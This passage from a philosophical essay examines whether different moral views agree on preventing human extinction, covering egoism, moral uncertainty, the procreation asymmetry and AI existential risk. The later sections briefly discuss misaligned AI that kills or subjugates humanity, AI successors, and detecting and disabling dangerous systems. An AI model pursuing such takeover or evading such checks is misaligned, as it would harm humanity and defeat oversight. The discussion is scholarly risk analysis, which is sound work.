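Even if she accepts Pummer's larger repair, the strength of her reasons to prevent extinction depends on whether her own good keeps growing with the number of people she helps. If saving eight billion people is eight billion times as good for her as saving one, she has very strong reasons to prevent extinction, but she will behave just like an altruist. If a life can contain only so much meaning, she may find as much of it in teaching children to read as in preventing extinction.

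The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers the egoist a reason to save the world that doesn't depend on how many people she helps. As Pummer reports him, our lives would lose most of their value if nobody came after us, so my life would contain vastly less well-being if the world ended a year after my death. This is quite plausible for someone who spends her life looking for a cure for cancer or restoring a forest, but less plausible for the pleasure of a meal or a friendship, unless she knows the end is coming and that knowledge spoils the pleasure.

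Scheffler's claim gives egoists a reason to care about what happens after they die, which hedonistic egoism does not. But it seems to require only enough later generations to carry on what we value, not trillions of people. The benefit to an egoist of donating also remains tiny. Even if the end of the world after her death were ten times as bad for her as losing her remaining 40 years, her $1,000 would buy the equivalent of only about a hundredth of a second of life, instead of a thousandth.

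Pummer's argument here therefore depends heavily on his standard of plausibility, which rules out most of the egoists who would disagree with him. The egoists who remain already count other people's good as part of their own, so their agreement with altruists is unsurprising and is weak evidence that very different outlooks support the same conclusion. There are good reasons to reject the harsher kind of egoism, but doing so limits the convergence claim to views with a substantial concern for others.

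The standard is harder to defend when it excludes views that do have this concern. The essay requires any minimally plausible form of deontology to be partly concerned with promoting the good impartially. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) assumes the opposite. He now defends a person-affecting view on which an act is never a duty just because it would make the world better. On this view, we must rescue a drowning child because the child could object if we didn't.

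Pummer's own later view is not minimally plausible by the essay's standard. He still thinks there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, and denies only that the happiness of possible future people is a source of it. The convergence claim could still hold under a looser standard, where a view must give weight to the good of others but need not require us to promote the good as such. The claim would then have to rest on reasons like the deaths of existing people, not on the trillions who might come later.

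### Weighing moral views by confidence

Pummer's last argument is for people who reject all the views he has appealed to so far. They might be wrong, and he thinks they should take that possibility into account. One way to do so is to weigh each moral view by how confident we are in it. If *p*₁ is my confidence in one view and *C*₁(*A*) is how strongly that view favours an act *A*, I should choose the act with the highest value of

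> *p*₁*C*₁(*A*) + *p*₂*C*₂(*A*) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example that makes this attractive. Suppose I am 49% confident that animals of some species matter morally, and I can benefit a human being very slightly by massively harming the animals. It seems reckless to go ahead just because they probably don't matter.

In Pummer's first case, a hedonistic egoist is 90% sure of her own view and 10% sure that one of the others is correct. He says she has "pretty strong reason" to reduce extinction risk. Suppose her 10% goes to an impartial view that counts only existing people. Her $1,000 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which is worth about 120 days of life if 8.2 billion people have 40 years left each. At 10% confidence, that counts as 12 days, far more than the thousandth of a second she would gain herself. But if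 a malaria charity can save a year of life for $50, the same $1,000 would buy 20 years, which count as two years. Her doubts about egoism give her a reason to help others, but on these figures she would help them more by paying for bed nets than by reducing extinction risk.

In the other case, Pummer says that if we are even 1% sure that future people's well-being matters, reducing extinction risk is arguably the most important thing in the world. With 8.2 billion people alive, the future outweighs the present at 1% confidence if it would contain more than 820 billion lives. That is a thousandth of the number he needs if future people have only 0.001% of the weight of the living. At ten billion new people per century, humanity would reach 820 billion in 8,200 years. In Thorstad's simple model, we should expect at least that many if the risk of extinction stays below about 1.2% per century.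 If the risk stays at one in six, we should expect only 50 billion, who at 1% confidence count for as much as 500 million living people.

### Comparing what is at stake

The calculation assumes that the death of a living person is equally bad on both views. This is reasonable when the views differ only about future people, because we can use what they share as a common scale. It is much harder to compare utilitarianism with a deontological view that forbids killing an innocent person to save five. There is no obvious way to tell whether breaking that rule is worse on the deontological view than four additional deaths are on the utilitarian one. Some moral views do not measure degrees of wrongness at all.

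The choice of scale can reverse Pummer's results. Ted Lockhart proposed that in any decision we should treat the difference between the best and worst options as equally large on every view. When there are only two options, this means we should always follow a view we are more than 50% confident in. The egoist who is 90% sure of her view keeps her money, and someone who is 99% sure that future people don't matter can ignore them, however many there might be. But Lockhart's method changes the scale from one decision to the next, so it can lead us to make a series of choices that is worse than another available series on every view we take seriously.

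Elizabeth Harman rejects the whole approach. She argues that ignorance of basic moral principles does not excuse wrongdoing, as it would if what we ought to do depended on our moral beliefs. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically. Pummer's 1% case is open to this complaint because it considers only one unlikely view. Someone who gives weight to a 1% chance that happy future lives are good should also give weight to a 1% chance that creating people is bad.

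### Tiny probabilities

If 1% confidence that future people matter is enough, much less may be enough too. With a trillion trillion possible future people, the future would outweigh the present even for someone who thought there was only a one in a hundred trillion chance that those people matter. Almost nobody can rule out a moral view with that much certainty, so the size of the future would decide the question for nearly everyone, whatever else they believed.

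The chance of making a difference can also be tiny. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pummer describes a choice between saving 100 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's potential. If only living people count and the alternative is extinction, that chance is worth about eight lives, and we should save the 100. If we are 1% confident that future people count fully, the chance is worth more than 100 lives as long as the future would contain more than about nine trillion people. We would then have to let 100 people die for something that will almost certainly make no difference, because of a moral view we think is almost certainly false.

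One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But any threshold seems arbitrary, and small risks add up if we keep ignoring them. Another is to limit how good an outcome can be. But as we approached the limit, saving one more person would count for less and less, just because we had already saved so many others.

There is also a direct argument for taking the long shot. Suppose we can benefit one person, chosen at random from a billion, or take a one-in-a-billion chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get more from the long shot, so each has a reason to prefer it. Yet if we always take such gambles, we can face a gamble that we must prefer to each of its possible outcomes, which is also hard to accept.

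In 2020 Pummer listed how to treat moral uncertainty and how much weight to give tiny probabilities among the questions philosophers urgently need to answer. His 1% case depends on particular answers to both.

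## Future suffering, permanent dystopia and AI risk

*Moral Agreement on Saving the World* (2015) deals with future suffering in a few sentences. Pummer concedes that the trillions of people who might live after us could be miserable, but he expects our descendants' lives to go "fantastically well". He also mentions moral views on which avoiding suffering matters much more than promoting happiness. He calls these views "non-crazy" but "fairly implausible", refers to other people's objections, and offers to give his own if a reader asks.

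It is hard to fit these views into the convergence claim. A view that isn't crazy would seem to be minimally plausible, and then the claim covers it. Pummer's optimism helps only if the extra weight on suffering is moderate. Suppose that a fraction *m* of future lives are miserable, each as bad as a happy life is good, and that a view gives suffering *k* times the weight of happiness. On that view, the future is good overall only if

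> 1 − *m* > *km*, or equivalently *k* < (1 − *m*)/*m*.

If one life in a hundred is miserable and the rest are happy, anyone who weights suffering less than 99 times as heavily as happiness can still think the future is good overall. But some people think no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering, even if only one life among trillions contains it.

One of Pummer's readers objected in simpler terms. The reader had no children and no wish for other people's distant descendants to exist, and preferred a future in which "everybody just stops breeding" to a bigger one full of war and torture. Five years later, in his review of Ord's *The Precipice*, Pummer took much the same idea seriously as a challenge.

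### Ord's five arguments

Ord is concerned with existential risk in the wide sense, the risk that humanity loses its long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. He gives five arguments for reducing it:

- A catastrophe could make people now alive suffer and die.
- It could prevent trillions of good future lives, along with beauty and human achievement.
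- Past generations made great sacrifices for us, and we may owe it to them to pass the benefits on.
- Humanity as a whole needs virtues such as prudence, just as a person does.
- We may be the only rational beings in the universe.

Pummer agrees that a decent range of moral views support Ord's conclusion, but he thinks the range leaves out important ones. Debts to the past are a small part of deontology, and prudence on behalf of a civilisation is a small part of virtue ethics. More typical ideas from the same traditions may count against the conclusion, as the doctrine of doing and allowing does in Pummer's asteroid case, so finding one supportive idea in a tradition doesn't show that the tradition as a whole favours survival.

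This matters in practice because Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and work out the best kind of future afterwards, in what he calls the Long Reflection. That plan assumes we already know survival is worth securing. Pummer thinks we need to address some of the ethical questions before then.

### The procreation asymmetry

Many consequentialists and deontologists accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. If humanity survives, some future people will almost certainly be miserable, and on this view the happiness of others can't offset their misery.

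Suppose that ten trillion people will live if we avoid extinction, and that one in a thousand of them will be miserable. Then ten billion miserable lives count against survival, and the other 9.99 trillion lives don't count in its favor. A larger future therefore makes survival worse here, whereas it made extinction worse in the consequentialist argument.

According to Pummer, defenders of the asymmetry could add that neither beauty and achievement nor debts to our ancestors justify so much misery. They could say there might even be prudential reasons to favour a peaceful extinction, for example through globally coordinated mass sterilisation. They would agree that a violent catastrophe is very bad for the people it kills, but could still argue that trillions of miserable lives would be worse than billions of deaths, or that the people living those lives would have the stronger complaint.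 Pummer presents these arguments as what defenders of a respectable view could say, without endorsing them.

The convergence claim depends on an assumption, *E*, about what future lives would be like. If *E* meant that nobody would ever be miserable, defenders of the asymmetry would have no objection to survival, but nobody can reasonably expect trillions of lives to include no miserable ones. If *E* means only that most lives would be good, the asymmetry may favour extinction even when *E* is true. In that case, the convergence claim is false unless we can show that the asymmetry is not minimally plausible.

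### Keeping options open

Ord replies that even someone fairly confident of the asymmetry could be wrong. If happy lives do count, extinction would prevent an extremely good future. If humanity survives and later becomes sure that the asymmetry is correct, it can still bring itself to a peaceful end. Ord concludes that we should survive and keep thinking about the question, because we can't undo extinction.

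Pummer answers that survival can also lock us into a terrible future. This might be a permanent dystopia, with centuries of misery for everyone. Or it might be a world that most people would call wonderful, in which trillions live well each century and one person is miserable. That future would be terrible too if no amount of happiness can compensate for that person's suffering.

A simple model shows what they disagree about. Give extinction now a value of zero. Suppose that survival leads with probability *p* to a good future worth *G*, and with probability *q* to a terrible one that costs *B* and that nobody can end. In every other case, our descendants see that things are going badly and stop before much harm has occurred. Survival is better than extinction if

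> *pG* > *qB*.

Ord's reply works for bad futures that people can still leave, but those futures are already excluded from the formula, so it does not reduce *qB*. The rulers of a dystopia might also be content with it and not want to end it. Pummer allows that the full calculation may favour survival, but perhaps by a relatively narrow margin. If so, the conclusion that survival is "very important" would need more support.

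Ord also suggests that our descendants could travel through the universe and relieve the suffering of alien life. Pummer expects deontologists to object to creating miserable people for this purpose. A moderate deontologist might allow it to prevent far greater suffering, but we have only a chance of finding aliens we can help. The argument therefore depends on how much weight to give tiny probabilities.

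### Mogensen on neutral lives

Mogensen argues that the asymmetry does not favour extinction, and so does not support *anti-natalism*, the view that we should stop having children. The argument for extinction assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad. Mogensen thinks anyone who accepts the asymmetry has good reason to reject this assumption. His example compares three outcomes. The numbers stand for lifetime well-being, and a life below zero is not worth living.

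| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B is A plus two lives worth living, so according to the asymmetry A is not better than B. C contains the same people as B, and Csaba's gain of four seems to outweigh Beom-seok's loss of two, so C is better than B. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it isn't. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a miserable life.

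The happy life has neutralised the bad one, although it adds no value of its own. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

The neutrality of adding happy lives can cancel out good things too, which is a problem for Pummer's original thesis. Suppose we can raise Afryea's well-being from 5 to 6, but only by also creating Beom-seok at 1. A world with both at 5 would be better than this, since it has more total well-being, shared equally. But the world with both at 5 is not better than Afryea living alone at 5, because it only adds a happy life. So the world in which Afryea has 6 can't be better than her living alone at 5 either, even though she gains.

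Saving the eight billion people now alive may be a benefit of the same kind. This is good for them, but it also leads to trillions of new lives, and the neutrality of those lives might cancel the benefit. In that case, defenders of the asymmetry would not have to welcome extinction, but they might be unable to say that survival is better.

Mogensen's argument is about which outcomes are better, so it does not answer a deontologist who thinks miserable people would have a complaint against us for letting them come into existence. Broome avoids greedy neutrality by denying that happy lives are neutral. Anyone who follows him can return to the argument from future people but must give up the asymmetry.

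### Permission without a duty

Pummer returned to the asymmetry in the Parfit Memorial Lecture on 12 June 2024. He distinguishes a *requiring* reason, which can make an act our duty, from a *permitting* reason, which can make an otherwise wrong act permissible but can't make it a duty. On his view, future suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create the lives that contain it, while future happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create people.

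In one of Pummer's cases, pressing a button would create two people. Albert would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and Zara would have six months of suffering and no happiness. Zara's suffering is a requiring reason not to press the button, but Albert's happiness can defeat it. Pummer can therefore avoid saying that it is always wrong to create many happy people along with one slightly miserable person, while still denying that anyone has a duty to press the button.

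The distinction gives defenders of the asymmetry a way to oppose nuclear war. People now alive have a claim on us to save them. If someone objects that some of their descendants will be miserable, the happiness of other descendants can help answer the objection. Because that happiness can only permit an act, it does not cancel the claim of the living. This could give Pummer much of what he wanted in 2015 for catastrophes that kill people. But if everyone freely chose not to have children, the happiness of the people they might have had would not make that choice wrong.

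### Why AI is different from asteroids and pandemics

Someone who thinks a peaceful extinction would be good can still think a permanent dystopia would be terrible. In his review, Pummer infers that moral views agree more widely about avoiding permanent dystopia than about reducing existential risk as a whole. He adds that dystopia seems to make up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other existential risks.

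Ord is worried about an AI system that is more capable than humans in every respect and has goals that conflict with our flourishing. Such a system could kill everyone or keep people alive under terrible conditions. A tyrant might also use AI to stay in power indefinitely. An asteroid impact might lead to a bad government too, but only indirectly, through the collapse that follows.

In 2020 Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the AI risk is of dystopia and all of the pandemic risk is of extinction. Someone who regards both outcomes as equally bad would consider the AI risk three times as serious as the pandemic risk. Someone who wants only to avoid dystopia would count two percentage points of the AI risk and none of the pandemic risk.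 They might even worry that preventing a pandemic would leave more people alive to suffer in a later dystopia, though they would have to weigh this against the deaths prevented.

AI is therefore the priority on both views, but they may support different kinds of work on it. A safety measure might stop an AI from killing us without restoring our control over our lives. It would then reduce the risk of extinction partly by increasing the risk of dystopia. Someone who cares equally about extinction and dystopia might think this is no improvement, and a defender of the asymmetry might think it makes things worse.

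Newer estimates of AI risk vary enormously. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, explain how such large differences can arise. They consider four ways in which humanity might survive over the next few thousand years:

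- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- We reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk is about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think these challenges are serious enough to make a risk of at least 5% hard to avoid.

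These figures don't separate the risk of dystopia from other existential risks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as existential catastrophes, along with literal extinction. They exclude cases in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. People with different moral views may also disagree about what counts as a dystopia, though they would agree much more easily about a world in which everyone is miserable. If AI kept everyone comfortable but made all their important decisions, a hedonist might see nothing wrong, while someone who valued autonomy might be horrified.

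### If AI replaced humanity

If an AI killed every human being and then built its own civilisation, the wording of Pummer's essay would not cover the disaster, because intelligent beings would remain on Earth. Pummer cares about sentient life rather than humanity as such, so by his standard, how bad the outcome was would depend largely on whether the AI could have experiences and whether they would be good ones.

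Some people would welcome AI successors. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records four speakers who argue that AI could carry life that began on Earth into space. A utilitarian might welcome such successors if they were happy enough. But someone with a person-affecting view would still object to the deaths of eight billion people, and someone who wants to conserve humanity would not accept a replacement very unlike us.

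Mogensen discusses the further possibility that what matters is whether good values continue to govern the future. We might then accept descendants with very strange minds and bodies, as long as they became that way for the right reasons. We would have little confidence in a successor that seized power from us. So two people can agree that we should save the world but disagree about whether a particular future would count as saving it.

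### Disagreement about what to do

Even people who agree about the danger may disagree about whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the future if we survive. In a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants noted that extinction prevention appeals to a much broader coalition, which makes support easier to find but also makes it more likely that others will do the work anyway. One participant thought we were considerably more likely to lock in lasting institutions this century than to go extinct. Another thought extinction was at least as likely, and worried that without such a lock-in, later events would erase the effects of our attempts to improve society's values. Preventing dystopia may also attract a broad coalition, but people agree far less about which good future to aim for.

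Economists can make a case for large spending on AI safety without counting future people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was higher, at 5% or 10%.

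How much to spend also depends on whether the spending works. Let *e* be the share of the avoidable risk that a full year's GDP would remove, *T* the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* the value of removing all the avoidable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the model, it is best to spend nothing if, approximately,

> *e* × *T* × *W* < 1.

In Jones's main case, *e* = 0.5, *T* = 10 and *W* = 0.6, so their product is 3, and the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best level would be zero. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in about 33%.

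This supports Pummer's claim that people who give no weight to future generations can still have strong reasons to reduce the risk. But the conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to a life, and commenters in the Forum debate objected that officials designed such figures for much smaller trade-offs. Jones also assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

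Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to develop it, and also counts only people now alive. He supposes that we have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that its medical advances would give us 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises our life expectancy when

> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

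which is true for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI would give us only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33%. In Pummer's essay, the prospect of life extension gave existing people a further reason to prevent extinction. Here it gives them a reason to accept an enormous risk of it.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. When waiting makes AI safer, his models often favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He says the analysis does not by itself imply any policy. In a discussion of the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he adds that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Ord told Robert Wiblin in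 July 2026 that he favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling case for lifting it.

Counting future people can make a huge difference to how long we should delay advanced AI. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose that successful AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If we also count ten trillion future people equally, a reduction of about six in a million is enough.
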